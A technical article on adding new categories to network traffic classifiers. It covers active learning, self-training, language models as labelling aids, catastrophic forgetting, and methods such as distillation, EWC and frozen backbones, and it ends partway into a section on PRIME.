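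They first tested these methods without active learning, by adding a fourth category to a three-category classifier. One dataset contained VPN traffic such as chat and voice calls, which a small network classified from 23 statistics per flow. The other contained traffic from Google services using QUIC, a protocol that encrypts more of the handshake than TLS does. Classifying it required a much larger network. The scores are weighted F1, which, unlike macro-F1, gives more weight to categories with more flows. Each score is the best result for its method, and the VPN scores are averages over three small training samples.

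| Method | VPN traffic | QUIC traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the final layer | 78% | 66% |
| Add an output beside frozen ones | 34% | Not tested |
| Dense neural adapter | 84% | 18% |
| BLSTM neural adapter | 85% | 51% |
| Full retraining | 86% | 99% |

The neural adapters nearly matched full retraining on VPN traffic, but every method fell far short of it on QUIC. A method that works on a small network may therefore fail on a larger one.

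The poor score for adding one output may come from the network's design, which gives the new output its own softmax. A softmax over a single score always equals 1, so the network would tend to assign every flow to the new category. Most versions of this method scored about 31%, roughly what a classifier would get on this dataset by doing that. The result is therefore weak evidence against adding an output in general.

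### How far 30 labels went

The active-learning tests used only the VPN traffic. Over five rounds with b set to 3, the expert labelled at most 30 flows, and the system added 90 old ones. The table shows the range of weighted F1 across the three extension methods and two ways of dividing the traffic into batches.

| Labelling | One added category | Two added categories |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 expert labels | 84–86% | 56–67% |
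| Up to 60 expert labels | Not tested | 63–67% |
| No expert | 55–63% | Not tested |
| Full retraining | 86% | 69% |

With one added category, the BLSTM adapter matched full retraining. Results were much worse with two, but full retraining also fell, to 69%, so most of the decline came from the harder task. Doubling the number of labels did not improve the best score. Malekghaini and colleagues suggest that the adapters did worse with two categories because each extension doubles the number of parameters to train.

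The version without an expert labelled all 30 of the lowest-confidence flows as the new category. It reached at most 63%, probably because some of those flows were difficult examples of old categories.

These results come from a very small dataset. The unlabelled training set had 1,264 flows, and the data split implies a test set of about 340, so a difference of one percentage point is only three or four flows.

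New traffic was also unusually easy to find because it made up nearly half of the dataset. The 30 new flows were 3.7% of those available, so the new category had about 800 flows. In the tests without active learning, the BLSTM adapter also reached 86% with 30 randomly chosen flows from the new category and 90 old ones. Choosing flows by confidence therefore had no visible advantage once someone knew which flows were new. Its main benefit would be finding new flows, which this dataset did not test well.

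If 1% of the flows on a network are new, an expert who picks flows at random must examine about 3,000 to find 30 new ones. If a detector produces a queue in which 4.5% of flows are new, as in the earlier million-flow example, the expert must examine about 670. If half the flows in the queue are new, the expert must examine about 60. Better detection can therefore save far more work than a training method that needs slightly fewer examples.

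Labelling whole clusters can reduce the work further. But in the earlier example of a game cluster with 5% botnet traffic, the expert would have to inspect 59 randomly chosen flows, rather than ten, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one botnet flow.

### Labels that the model generates itself

A model can also add its own confident predictions to the training data, as M3S-UPD does. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) calls this self-training. *SOUL* (Amalapuram, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) combines self-training with a vote among stored flows. It separates attacks from benign traffic, so it adapts to new attacks but does not add categories.

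The classifier predicts a label for each new flow, and the system keeps predictions with a confidence of at least 90%. It then compares each of these flows with its replay memory, a stored sample of labelled old traffic. The most similar stored flows vote on the label, and the system keeps the prediction only if it matches the vote. The system then accepts a random share of the remaining predictions, based on how often this procedure was right on earlier traffic. Analysts label more flows until the automatic and analyst labels together cover a set proportion of the new data, which was 20% in the main experiments.

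Amalapuram and colleagues compared the system with six incremental methods that had labels for all the data. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve for attacks, averaged over time, where 1 is perfect. Their system scored 0.989 on the dataset CICIDS-2017, compared with 0.778 for the best of the other methods. On the other three datasets, it had the highest score once, tied for the highest once and came second once, with 0.783 against 0.823. The results support their claim that the system performs nearly as well as supervised methods, at least for the six they tested. The experiment did not include full retraining, which might have done better than every method tested.

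The saving in labels was smaller than the 20% figure might suggest. Amalapuram and colleagues report that the system supplied 11% to 45% of the labels required for new traffic, and analysts supplied the rest. On the dataset with the largest saving, analysts still had to provide 72,101 labels, which would take one person about 150 eight-hour days at one minute per label. The largest dataset required 2.67 million labels.

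The two checks can also fail together, because the classifier learned from the same kind of traffic that fills the replay memory. If a new attack closely resembles ordinary browsing, the classifier may label it benign with high confidence, and the vote among stored browsing flows will give the same label. The next update would then reinforce the mistake. The results can also depend heavily on the settings. On the largest dataset, raising the majority required in the vote from 95% to 99% increased the score on new attacks from 0.585 to 0.725.

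Another weakness is that the system is designed on the assumption that attacks will be about as common as before. In CICIDS-2017, attacks made up 2% of the first two days' traffic but between 21% and 48% on each of the next three. On the third day, the labelled sample included only 1,545 attacks, while a representative sample would have included 24,611. The system still scored 0.982 on the new traffic, so this error did little harm there.

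When an operator adds a category, self-generated labels are mainly useful after an expert has labelled the first examples, because a vote among stored flows can only return a label that one of them already has.

### Language models as labelling assistants

A language model could read a record of a flow's packets and suggest a label with reasons, but early results were poor. *TrafficLLM* (2025) tested general chat models on traffic analysis and found that they tended to guess, describe the data or recommend steps for a person to take.

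*Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (Gosálvez-White, Magán-Carrión and colleagues, 2026) tested more basic skills by asking four open models 19 factual questions about real traffic, such as which addresses appeared and which connections failed. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, answered 60% of the questions fully correctly when given roughly 180 packets, and 39% when given twice as many. Common errors included miscounting packets, confusing client and server, and inventing values when the correct answer was "none". These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what an assistant could do now.

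Language models may already be more reliable at checking answers. Gosálvez-White and colleagues gave another model the correct answers and had it grade 608 responses. Its grades matched a human grader's on 95.1% of them (kappa 0.92) and were stricter in 29 of the 30 disagreements. A similar model could check an expert's labels against written rules and device logs and flag any mismatches.

An expert should still review anything a model writes. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts examined detection rules written by a language model and found wrong ports, wrong traffic directions and missing detection logic. A labelling rule with the wrong port could mislabel thousands of flows.

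## Why does learning a new category erase earlier ones?

If an operator trains the classifier only on expert-labelled flows from a new category, the classifier usually learns that category quickly but loses most of the old ones. This catastrophic forgetting happens because the training no longer penalises mistakes on flows from the old categories.

### The discovery

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 9 + 1, until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 sums involving two. After one round of the new training, it could no longer answer the old sums correctly. It even got worse at first on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. In a related experiment, a network that practised both sets of material together learned both, so it had enough capacity. In 1990, Roger Ratcliff found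 the same kind of forgetting in both small and large network models of recognition memory.

Researchers call the underlying trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma. A lookup table is perfectly stable, because adding an entry leaves the others alone, but it cannot answer a question it has not stored. A neural network can, because similar inputs share weights, and this sharing also lets new training disturb old answers. Too little stability appears as forgetting, and too little plasticity as intransigence. (A network can also become gradually worse at learning anything new over many updates. This is loss of plasticity, a separate problem that Qin and colleagues designed PRIME to resist.)

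### How training lowers the old scores

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. If c is the correct category, the softmax formula gives

loss = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The gradient, which shows how the loss changes as the score of category k rises, is then

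gradient on z_k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is 1 for the correct category and 0 for all the others. Training moves each score against its gradient. On a flow from the new category, the new category's gradient is negative, so its score rises. Each old category's gradient is simply its own probability, which is always positive, so its score falls. A batch that holds only new traffic therefore pushes down every old category, and pushes hardest on the one that the classifier mistook the new traffic for.

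These changes reach old flows through the head's weights. Category k's score is the inner product of its weights w_k and the flow's feature vector f, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A training step with learning rate η changes the weights to

w_k − η × (p_k − y_k) × f

The same step changes category k's score on an old flow with feature vector g by

−η × (p_k − y_k) × (f · g)

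Training on a new flow changes an old flow's scores more when the two flows' features are more similar. In many networks, the last step before the head replaces negative features with zero. The inner product of two flows' features is then never negative, so training on the new category can raise that category's score on old flows but not lower it.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier knows categories A and B, and the operator adds C. One old flow belongs to A and one new flow belongs to C. Both initially score 4 for A and 0 for B and C, so the classifier gives each a 96% probability of being A. Their feature vectors each have length 1, and their inner product is 0.8. The operator trains only the head, using just the new flow and a learning rate of 0.5.

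In the first step, the gradients on the new flow's scores are 0.965 for A, 0.018 for B and −0.982 for C, so its score for A falls by 0.48 and its score for C rises by 0.49. The old flow's scores change by 0.8 times as much, to 3.61 for A and 0.39 for C. The table shows the later steps.

| Steps | New flow: A | New flow: C | Old flow: A | Old flow: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
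| 1 | 3.52 | 0.49 | 3.61 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 1.59 | 2.56 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 2.72 | 1.97 | 2.17 |

After five steps the classifier labels the new flow correctly, and after eight it mislabels the old one. Category B loses only 0.17 on the new flow because the classifier never gave it much probability.

Stopping after five, six or seven steps would leave both flows correct. But after five steps the classifier gives the new flow only a 51% probability of being C, and training normally continues until the probability is much higher. Real old flows have different margins, so no single stopping point would keep them all correct. If the two flows were less similar, with an inner product of 0.4, the old flow would stay correct for more than 100 steps.

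An old flow from A in the training batch would counteract this by pushing A's score up. The size of the push is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to A for that flow, so it grows from 0.04 at the start to 0.57 after eight steps. Old examples therefore counteract forgetting most strongly once it has begun.

### Bias of the head towards recent categories

Repeating these steps over thousands of new flows leaves the head biased. A category's score depends on both the length and direction of its weight vector, so a category with a longer vector can score highest even when the flow's direction is closer to another category's. In *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Lesort, George and Rish (2021) trained a head on five pairs of image classes in turn, and the most recent pair ended up with clearly longer weight vectors. Keeping a few old examples does not fully prevent this.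 According to *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023), the new categories' weight vectors still grow longer than the others when new examples greatly outnumber the stored ones.

In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that helps separate the head's role in forgetting from the backbone's. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and added ten classes at a time without keeping any old images. In some runs they froze the backbone after the first ten classes, and in some they froze the old classes' head weights. The table gives the final accuracy on all 100 classes.

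| Backbone | Head weights of old classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 7.9% |
| Trained | Frozen | 10.1% |
| Frozen | Trained | 5.3% |
| Frozen | Frozen | 14.4% |

A model that recognised the last ten classes perfectly and nothing else would score 10%. With the features fixed, the model scored only 5.3%, which shows that training the head can ruin a classifier even when the features don't change. Protecting the old head weights as well raised the score to 14.4%, which is still very poor, partly because a backbone trained on ten classes has not learned features for the other 90.

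In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured more directly how much of the accuracy loss comes from the head. They added the same 100 classes in five batches of 20, keeping 2,000 old images. They then froze the backbone and retrained only the head on all the original training data. Accuracy rose by about 20 points, so the features had kept much more information than the biased head could use. They attribute the remaining gap to the backbone.

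A different kind of head can also avoid much of the bias. *STABLE* (2026) compares ordinary heads with ones that assign each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. For three existing methods that add classes in 100 steps, switching to the second kind of head raised accuracy from 27–39% to 69–73%. With 50 steps on an easier dataset, the gain was smaller (18 to 27 points), which fits the idea that the bias grows with the number of updates.

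### Movement of the backbone's features

When the backbone trains too, the features themselves change. The gradient on a flow's feature vector is

(p_1 − y_1) × w_1 + (p_2 − y_2) × w_2 + … + (p_K − y_K) × w_K

so each step moves a new flow's features towards the new category's weights and away from those of the old category it resembled. The same backbone computes the features of old flows, and they move as well. The head may then fail on them even if its own weights have not changed, because it learned where those features used to be.

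Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, measured how much of this damage is permanent. They trained a network on ten batches of ten CIFAR-100 classes and told it which batch each test image came from, so bias between batches could not affect the result. Accuracy on the first batch still fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. They then used the original images to train a new head for those ten classes on the changed features, and accuracy recovered to 64.8%.

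About 44 of the 61 lost points thus came from a mismatch between the head and the moved features, which a new head could repair. The other 17 came from the loss of information that a simple head could extract. The repair required the old training images, so an operator who has deleted the old traffic could not make it.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, reached a similar conclusion without retraining the head. In one test, a network learned five classes of images and then five more, and its accuracy on the original five fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. They fitted a linear function that mapped the moved features back towards their old positions, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The recovery was incomplete for every training method they tested except distillation, which trains the updated network to reproduce the old one's outputs. With some of the other methods,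 recovery also became slightly harder after more updates.

Some of this movement happens within a few training steps. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, found that images of new classes initially land near or between the clusters of old ones, and that training on a mix of new and stored images then displaces the old clusters. To test the cause, they left the old classes out of the softmax when training on new images, so those images could not push the old classes' scores down. Old and new classes still competed on the stored images. The change greatly reduced the displacement and improved accuracy, which is good evidence that the downward push moves features as well as biasing the head.

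### No comparison between old and new

A backbone could keep all its old features and still be unable to tell old categories from new ones. Suppose a classifier first learns to separate chat from video, which it can do by packet size alone. In an update, it then learns to separate email from file downloads, and packet size is again enough. Chat and email both use small packets, so separating them might require timing. If no training batch contains both, the backbone isn't trained to use timing to tell them apart.

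Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, isolated this effect by keeping all the old images, so that missing data could not cause forgetting. They trained one backbone to distinguish every class from every other, and another to distinguish only classes within the same batch. They then froze each backbone and trained a head on it using all the classes. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100.

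| Old images kept per class | Batches | Backbone compares all classes | Backbone compares within batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 66.8% | 56.6% |
| All | 20 | 67.0% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 10 | 40.6% | 34.8% |
| 20 | 20 | 34.2% | 26.8% |

With all the data available, the backbone that compared classes only within batches scored 10 points lower than one that compared all classes when there were ten batches, and 15 points lower when there were twenty. Smaller batches leave more pairs of classes that the backbone never has to separate. Reducing the stored images to 20 per class lowered its score by a further 22 to 25 points, so the missing comparison explains some of the loss in this experiment, but not the largest part. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that much of the rest arises because learning one class no longer improves the features used for others.

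They also argue that the usual measure of forgetting is misleading when the list of categories grows. With ten batches and 20 stored images per class, it gave an average loss of 28.8 points. When they repeated the measurement on the classes known at each earlier stage and let the model choose only among those classes, the loss was 0.4 points. The model could still separate the old classes from one another about as well as before, but it confused them with newer ones.

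This distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but it does not help the user of the classifier. A firewall cannot exclude the new categories from the choice, so a botnet flow that the classifier labels as a new game gets through either way. Such confusion can be large without stored images. Masana and colleagues' fine-tuned model with frozen old head weights scored 10.1% in the earlier table, but 38.3% when they specified which batch each image came from.

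The losses caused by the head, the features and the missing comparison cannot be added together, because these causes interact and each experiment removes a different one from a different starting point. All the experiments used images, so their percentages are a poor guide to the losses on traffic, although the same gradient applies.

### What makes traffic harder

Flows from different applications can be very similar or even identical, like the short control flows that Huang and Yang found. In the worked example, the classifier initially gave the new flow a 96% probability of belonging to A. That level of confidence is realistic, since a classifier that Saleem and colleagues tested misclassified FreeNet video as browsing just as confidently. If a neural network made the same mistake, the first updates on video would strongly lower its scores for browsing.

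An experiment on images supports the idea that overlap increases forgetting. Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning*, gave each new batch of CIFAR-100 images a different visual style, which separated their features from those of earlier batches. Forgetting fell from 59 points to 26 under iCaRL, a method that stores old examples, and also fell under four of the five other methods. It rose from 4 points to 13 under the fifth, L2P, which keeps its backbone frozen and trains only a small set of added inputs. New traffic categories seldom differ from old ones as clearly as these visual styles differ from each other.

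Traffic classifiers are often small, which may add to the problem. In a network as small as Bovenzi and colleagues', many categories must share a few features. When Davari and colleagues made their image network four times as wide, accuracy on the first batch rose from 64.8% to 70.5% with a fresh head, but barely changed with the existing head, from 20.8% to 21.2%. A larger backbone may therefore preserve more information without helping the operator until someone repairs the head. Malekghaini and colleagues' results are also evidence against treating size as a cure, since their updates fell much further short of full retraining on the larger of their two networks.

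Imbalance between common and rare categories is probably more serious. If an operator trained on Yang and colleagues' traffic in random batches of 256 flows, a typical application among the 635 ranked below the top 200 would appear in only about one batch in 55. Training on the other batches could only lower its score. Full retraining can tolerate this because each rare flow raises its category's score sharply when it does appear, but an update that leaves out the rare category has no such flows to raise it.

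Imbalance and overlap do the most harm when they occur together. Suppose an old and a new application both produce some flows with identical features, and the update includes 50,000 such flows from the new application and 20 stored ones from the old. The loss is lowest if the classifier gives each of these flows a 20 in 50,020 (0.04%) probability of belonging to the old application. It will then label all such flows as the new application, even if the two applications are equally common on the network. Wu and colleagues describe the same effect for images, where the boundary between similar classes moves in favour of the one with more examples.

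*A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (Belouadah, Popescu and Kanellos, 2020) treats forgetting as a problem of imbalanced data when some old examples are available. It corrects the classifier's scores for the difference in number between old and new examples. This can remove a bias towards the new category, but it cannot separate flows whose features are identical.

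### Why trees and nearest neighbours behave differently

A decision tree sorts flows through a series of tests, such as whether the third packet is larger than 500 bytes, until each flow reaches a leaf that holds a label. The tree has no shared weights for gradient steps to change. If an operator updates the counts in the leaves without changing the tests, a leaf's label can change to a new category once that category outnumbers the old one there, but the other leaves keep their labels. Forgetting is therefore limited to the leaves whose labels change, although it can still be severe if old and new flows share many leaves.

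Extending a random forest can erase old categories even when the old trees are unchanged. Suppose an operator adds 100 trees trained only on category C to a forest of 100 old trees. The new trees can output only one label, so they vote for C on every flow, while the old trees never vote for C. A flow from an old category can at best produce a tie, and C wins whenever the old trees disagree with each other. No tree has learned to distinguish C from the old categories. Training the new trees on both old and new traffic would let them learn this distinction.

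A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled flows and gives each incoming flow the label of the most similar ones. In the worked example, the distance between the two feature vectors is √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63. If the classifier stores both flows, another flow identical to the old one is at distance 0 from A and 0.63 from C. It therefore keeps its label however many times the operator adds the same new flow. The classifier gives an old flow the new label only when new flows are closer to it than the stored examples of its own category. This can happen often if the operator stores 20 old flows and 50,000 new ones from overlapping applications.

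A nearest-mean classifier needs less storage because it keeps only one average feature vector per category. With a frozen backbone, adding a category doesn't change the other averages, and the order in which categories arrive doesn't matter. Lesort and colleagues found that such heads performed well when classes arrived in steps, but worse than an ordinary head when all the data was available at once. With all the data from a set of 50 household objects, an ordinary head reached 76.3%, nearest-mean 71.5% and nearest-neighbour 65.5%. A version of nearest-mean that also accounts for how the features vary together reached 78.6%.

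These methods protect much less against forgetting if they use features from a neural backbone and the operator updates that backbone. The stored vectors still represent old flows as the previous backbone encoded them, and recomputing them requires the original flows.

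## Can a category be added without keeping any old traffic?

An operator can add a category using only the new traffic and the existing classifier, but the updated classifier often mislabels traffic from old categories as the new one. Methods for preventing this preserve the old classifier's outputs, restrict changes to its weights, freeze its backbone or enlarge the network. Some of them score much higher in tests where the model is given the batch of categories to choose from, but that information isn't available for live traffic.

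### Why the old traffic may be gone

Privacy rules can require an operator to delete traffic soon after processing it. *Adapter-Based Few-Shot Continual Learning for Malicious Packet Recognition* (Stein, Francia and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to avoid storing examples, and also warns that stored malware could leak or run by accident. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016), which deals with images, adds that old data may be unrecorded, proprietary or too cumbersome to use. For example, an operator who buys a trained classifier may never receive the data it was trained on.

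Storage is a weaker reason for discarding old traffic if the classifier needs only packet sizes, directions and times. The input that Bovenzi and colleagues used has 300 numbers per flow, or 1.2 kilobytes at four bytes each. At that size, twenty flows from each of 200 applications would take less than 5 megabytes, and all 140 million flows that Luxemburk and Čejka recorded would fit in about 170 gigabytes. Such records also cannot run as malware. They are still sensitive, because a classifier can use them to identify which applications somebody was using.

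### Distillation with Learning without Forgetting

Distillation trains the updated model to reproduce the previous model's outputs. Li and Hoiem's method, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), does this with new data alone. For a traffic classifier, the steps would be:

1. Run the old classifier on every new flow and record its probabilities for the old categories.
2. Add an output with random weights for each new category.
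3. Train only the weights of the new outputs until they stop improving.
4. Train all the weights together to minimise a combined loss.

The combined loss is

loss = L_new + λ × L_old + R

L_new is the usual cross-entropy on the expert's labels, and R is a small penalty on large weights. L_old measures how far the updated classifier's outputs have moved from the recorded ones, and λ scales L_old. Li and Hoiem set λ to 1 in most experiments. A larger value favours the old categories over the new ones.

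If y_i is the recorded probability of old category i, and q_i is the updated classifier's probability for it, then

L_old = −[y′_1 × ln q′_1 + y′_2 × ln q′_2 + …]

where y′_i = y_i^(1/T) / [y_1^(1/T) + y_2^(1/T) + …], and q′_i comes from q_i in the same way. T is the temperature. Values above 1 make small probabilities count for more. With T = 2, which Li and Hoiem chose, probabilities of 98% and 2% become 87.5% and 12.5%. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses an equivalent form that divides each score by T before applying softmax.

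Small probabilities are useful because they show which other old categories a flow resembles. Suppose the old classifier gives flows from a new game a 60% probability of being video and 30% of being chat. To reproduce those proportions, an updated classifier has to keep some of the features that separate video from chat. But if no flow from the game looks anything like email, the recorded outputs do little to preserve accuracy on email. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may be a poor sample of the old ones.

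The recorded outputs also contain no comparison between the old categories and the new one. In the earlier example, an old flow from A and a new flow from C both start with scores of 4 for A and 0 for B and C. Perfect distillation keeps the new flow's score for A exactly 4 points above its score for B, but training can still lower both and raise C. Once A and B have each fallen by 1.67 and C has risen by 3.33, the classifier gives the new flow a 73% probability of being C. The old flow's scores change 0.8 times as much, which leaves A and C tied at 2.67. Any further training mislabels the old flow, even though the distillation loss has stayed at its minimum.

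Li and Hoiem found that LwF preserved old abilities far better than fine-tuning, which simply continues training on new data. Another group tested a nearly identical method, found that much more of the old ability was lost, and concluded that the old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the datasets, since they started with a large dataset and added smaller ones, while the other group did the opposite. An operator adding a rare application is closer to Li and Hoiem's case. However, Li and Hoiem treated old and new categories as separate tasks with separate outputs, so their network never had to choose between an old category and a new one.

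An operator has an advantage over these image experiments because old applications usually still cross the network. If the rules allow brief processing of live traffic, the operator could record the old classifier's outputs on that traffic too, so that distillation would cover the old categories directly. Distillation would also copy the old classifier's mistakes, including its labels for any new traffic in the live data.

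Some methods that use distillation still depend on the old data. *NTC-CIL* (Gudla, Vollala and colleagues, 2025) combines LwF with a random forest and reports 97% accuracy on VPN and ordinary traffic, compared with 90% without LwF. But it trains a new forest on the original and new data together, and uses the old forest's probabilities only to weight the training examples. This is full retraining, so the result doesn't show that distillation can replace old traffic.

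### Penalties on weight changes

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) restricts the weights themselves. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to attaching a spring to each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. The loss is

loss = L_new + (λ/2) × [F_1 × (θ_1 − θ*_1)² + F_2 × (θ_2 − θ*_2)² + …]

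where θ_i is a weight's current value, θ*_i is its value before the update, and F_i is its importance. If one weight has an importance of 10 and another 0.1, moving the first costs 100 times as much as moving the second by the same amount.

The importance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in a weight:

F_i = average over old flows of [p_1 × (∂ ln p_1 / ∂θ_i)² + p_2 × (∂ ln p_2 / ∂θ_i)² + …]

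For a weight in the head that links feature f to category k, EWC's importance score is the average of p_k × (1 − p_k) × f², where p_k is the predicted probability of category k. The first two factors multiply to 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 98% sure. EWC therefore penalizes changes most for weights that affect uncertain decisions.

Computing F requires old traffic, so the operator has to do it before deleting the data. Afterwards, EWC needs only two stored numbers per weight. A small sample of old traffic may be enough. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) reached 84.6% accuracy on small images with 500 old examples per calculation, 84.9% with all the old examples, and 69.5% without EWC. In these tests, the network was given the pair of classes to choose from. Common shortcuts for computing F gave 83.3%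 to 83.8%. They can also change the best λ by orders of magnitude, so copying λ from another implementation is risky.

Repeated updates can also count the earliest data twice, as Huszár (2017) shows in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. Kirkpatrick and colleagues propose keeping a penalty for each earlier task, but the weights learned in the second task already reflect the first task's penalty. Van de Ven uses a version that addresses this double counting.

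Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, then on the same digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed order, and then on further shuffles. When they penalized changes to all weights equally, the network could not learn the later tasks properly. EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights more heavily, allowed it to learn them while retaining the earlier ones. The result supports weighting the penalty by importance, but every task used the same ten digit labels, so the experiment did not test adding a category.

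When an update adds a category, EWC has no importance values for the new output's weights, because that output did not exist before, so those weights can change freely. Suppose λ is so large that A's and B's weights cannot move in the worked example. Training can still raise C's score on the new flow to 5, against 4 for A, which again gives C a probability of 73%. C's score on the old flow is then 4, and the two categories tie. Classification of the old flow fails at the same point as under distillation, because training still uses only the new flow.

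### Why the test setting matters so much

Van de Ven and colleagues tested both methods with and without telling the model which batch of classes an image came from. The table adds a third method, a separate generative model for each class, and gives accuracy after the last batch.

| Method | Digits, batch given | Digits, all ten | CIFAR-100, batch given | CIFAR-100, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
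| No protection | 84.3% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| LwF | 99.6% | 21.9% | 78.6% | 25.6% |
| One generative model per class | Not tested | 93.8% | Not tested | 46.8% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 49.8% |

When the model was told which batch of classes each example came from, EWC and LwF nearly matched joint training. When it had to choose among all classes, EWC was almost useless on both datasets, and LwF helped only on CIFAR-100, where it reached about half the joint model's accuracy.

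*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes class-incremental learning as two problems: finding the right batch and finding the right class within it. The chance of a correct answer is the product of the two:

P(correct) = P(right batch) × P(right class, given the right batch)

A method can retain almost everything it learned within each batch of classes and still fail once deployed. On CIFAR-100, EWC identified the right class 76.3% of the time when it was told the batch, but only 8.2% of the time when it wasn't. This suggests that it picked the right batch roughly 11% of the time, about as often as if it had always chosen the same batch out of the ten. The equivalent estimate for LwF is 33%.

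Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that such methods fail because they preserve earlier decisions but provide no way to compare classes from different batches. They think a successful method may have to either replay old examples, real or generated, or compare each input with a separate template for every class.

Even when the categories stay the same, these methods have limited success on traffic. *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) trained detectors on 48 network domains in turn. EWC gave moderate gains over ordinary training, while LwF gave small gains and sometimes none.

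### Freezing the backbone

If the operator freezes the backbone, old flows keep the same features and only the head needs to change. But those features may not distinguish the new category. The head's only input is the feature vector, so it must give two flows with identical vectors the same scores. For example, if the backbone never learned to use timing, a botnet that sends chat-sized packets exactly once a minute would have the same features as chat, and no new head could separate them.

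Drichel, von Brandt and Meyer (2022), in *Detecting Unknown DGAs without Context Information*, considered this method for malware that generates domain names to find its control server. Their classifier sorts domain names, rather than flows, by the algorithm that generated them. To cover a new algorithm, an operator could add one output and freeze every other layer. Drichel and colleagues advise against this because the classifier could not learn new traits of that algorithm. Their network has only 3.21 million parameters and the training data is a fairly short list of names, so full retraining takes less than 15 minutes. They did not measure how much freezing would reduce accuracy, but there is little reason to accept that risk when retraining is so fast.

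They did measure how much worse a nearest-mean head performs. Its average F1 was 75.3%, compared with 80.8% for softmax, even though the backbone had trained on every category. But it found more of the names than softmax did for eight algorithms, all with relatively few examples, so it may suit rare categories better than its overall score suggests.

Stein and colleagues built a similar system for attack packets. They trained a backbone to fill in hidden bytes, adapted it to a few attack categories with 500 labelled packets each, and then froze it. To add a category, the system scales the feature vectors of five labelled packets to length 1 and averages them to form a prototype. It compares each incoming packet with the prototypes of all the categories added so far and assigns the label of the one closest in direction to the packet's feature vector.

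| Stage | CIC-IDS2017 categories | Accuracy | UNSW-NB15 categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 99.9% | 3 | 88.6% |
| First update | 7 | 83.8% | 5 | 74.8% |
| Second update | 10 | 71.0% | 7 | 64.7% |
| Third update | 13 | 61.1% | 9 | 58.6% |

This was a clear improvement over the best competing method without stored packets, which finished at 52.3% and 50.4%. A version that stored five old packets per category did no better on CIC-IDS2017. Still, a classifier that is wrong about four times in ten would be of little use for blocking attacks. Accuracy on old categories fell by about 9 points on average. Their prototypes and features had not changed, so the loss must come from old packets that were now closer to a new prototype. Much of the overall decline may come from having only five examples per new category and a longer list of categories, but how much is unknown without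 a joint model for comparison.

### One classifier per category

Another option is to give every category its own binary classifier, which only decides whether a flow belongs to that category. This is the one-versus-rest method. Each classifier turns its score into a probability separately:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

The probabilities no longer have to add up to one, so raising one category's probability does not automatically lower the others. If the classifiers share no trainable weights, adding a category does not change the old classifiers' outputs.

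An old flow's final label can still change, because the new classifier may give the flow a higher probability than the correct classifier does. Preventing this requires training the new classifier on negative examples that include old traffic. The old classifiers can also mislabel new traffic. For instance, the chat classifier was not trained on a newly added email application as a negative example, so it may label that application's flows as chat with high confidence.

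Chen, Zang and colleagues built a one-versus-rest system for mobile traffic in 2021. According to Gudla and colleagues, it was about as accurate as a conventional classifier with a fixed list of categories, and it selected training samples to balance effort against accuracy. This selection probably reduces the amount of old traffic needed for an update, but negative examples are still needed.

A generative model learns what one category's data looks like without needing negative examples, then estimates how likely that category is to produce a given input. The classifier picks the category with the highest estimate, so the categories never need to appear together in training. With this approach, the generative method in the earlier table reached 46.8% on CIFAR-100, only 3 points below joint training, without storing any images.

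That result is the strongest evidence here that a class can be added without old data, but the conditions were favourable. The network's first layers had already been trained on a similar set of images and stayed frozen, so the features probably suited the new classes. The generative models also added parameters, and the classifier has to run every category's model on each input, which for 200 applications means 200 estimates per flow.

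### Growing the network with PRIME

An operator can add neurons for a new category instead of fitting it into the existing weights. PRIME, a 2025 system by Qin and colleagues, adds them only when an ordinary update appears to be failing. It stores no old traffic and works in four stages.

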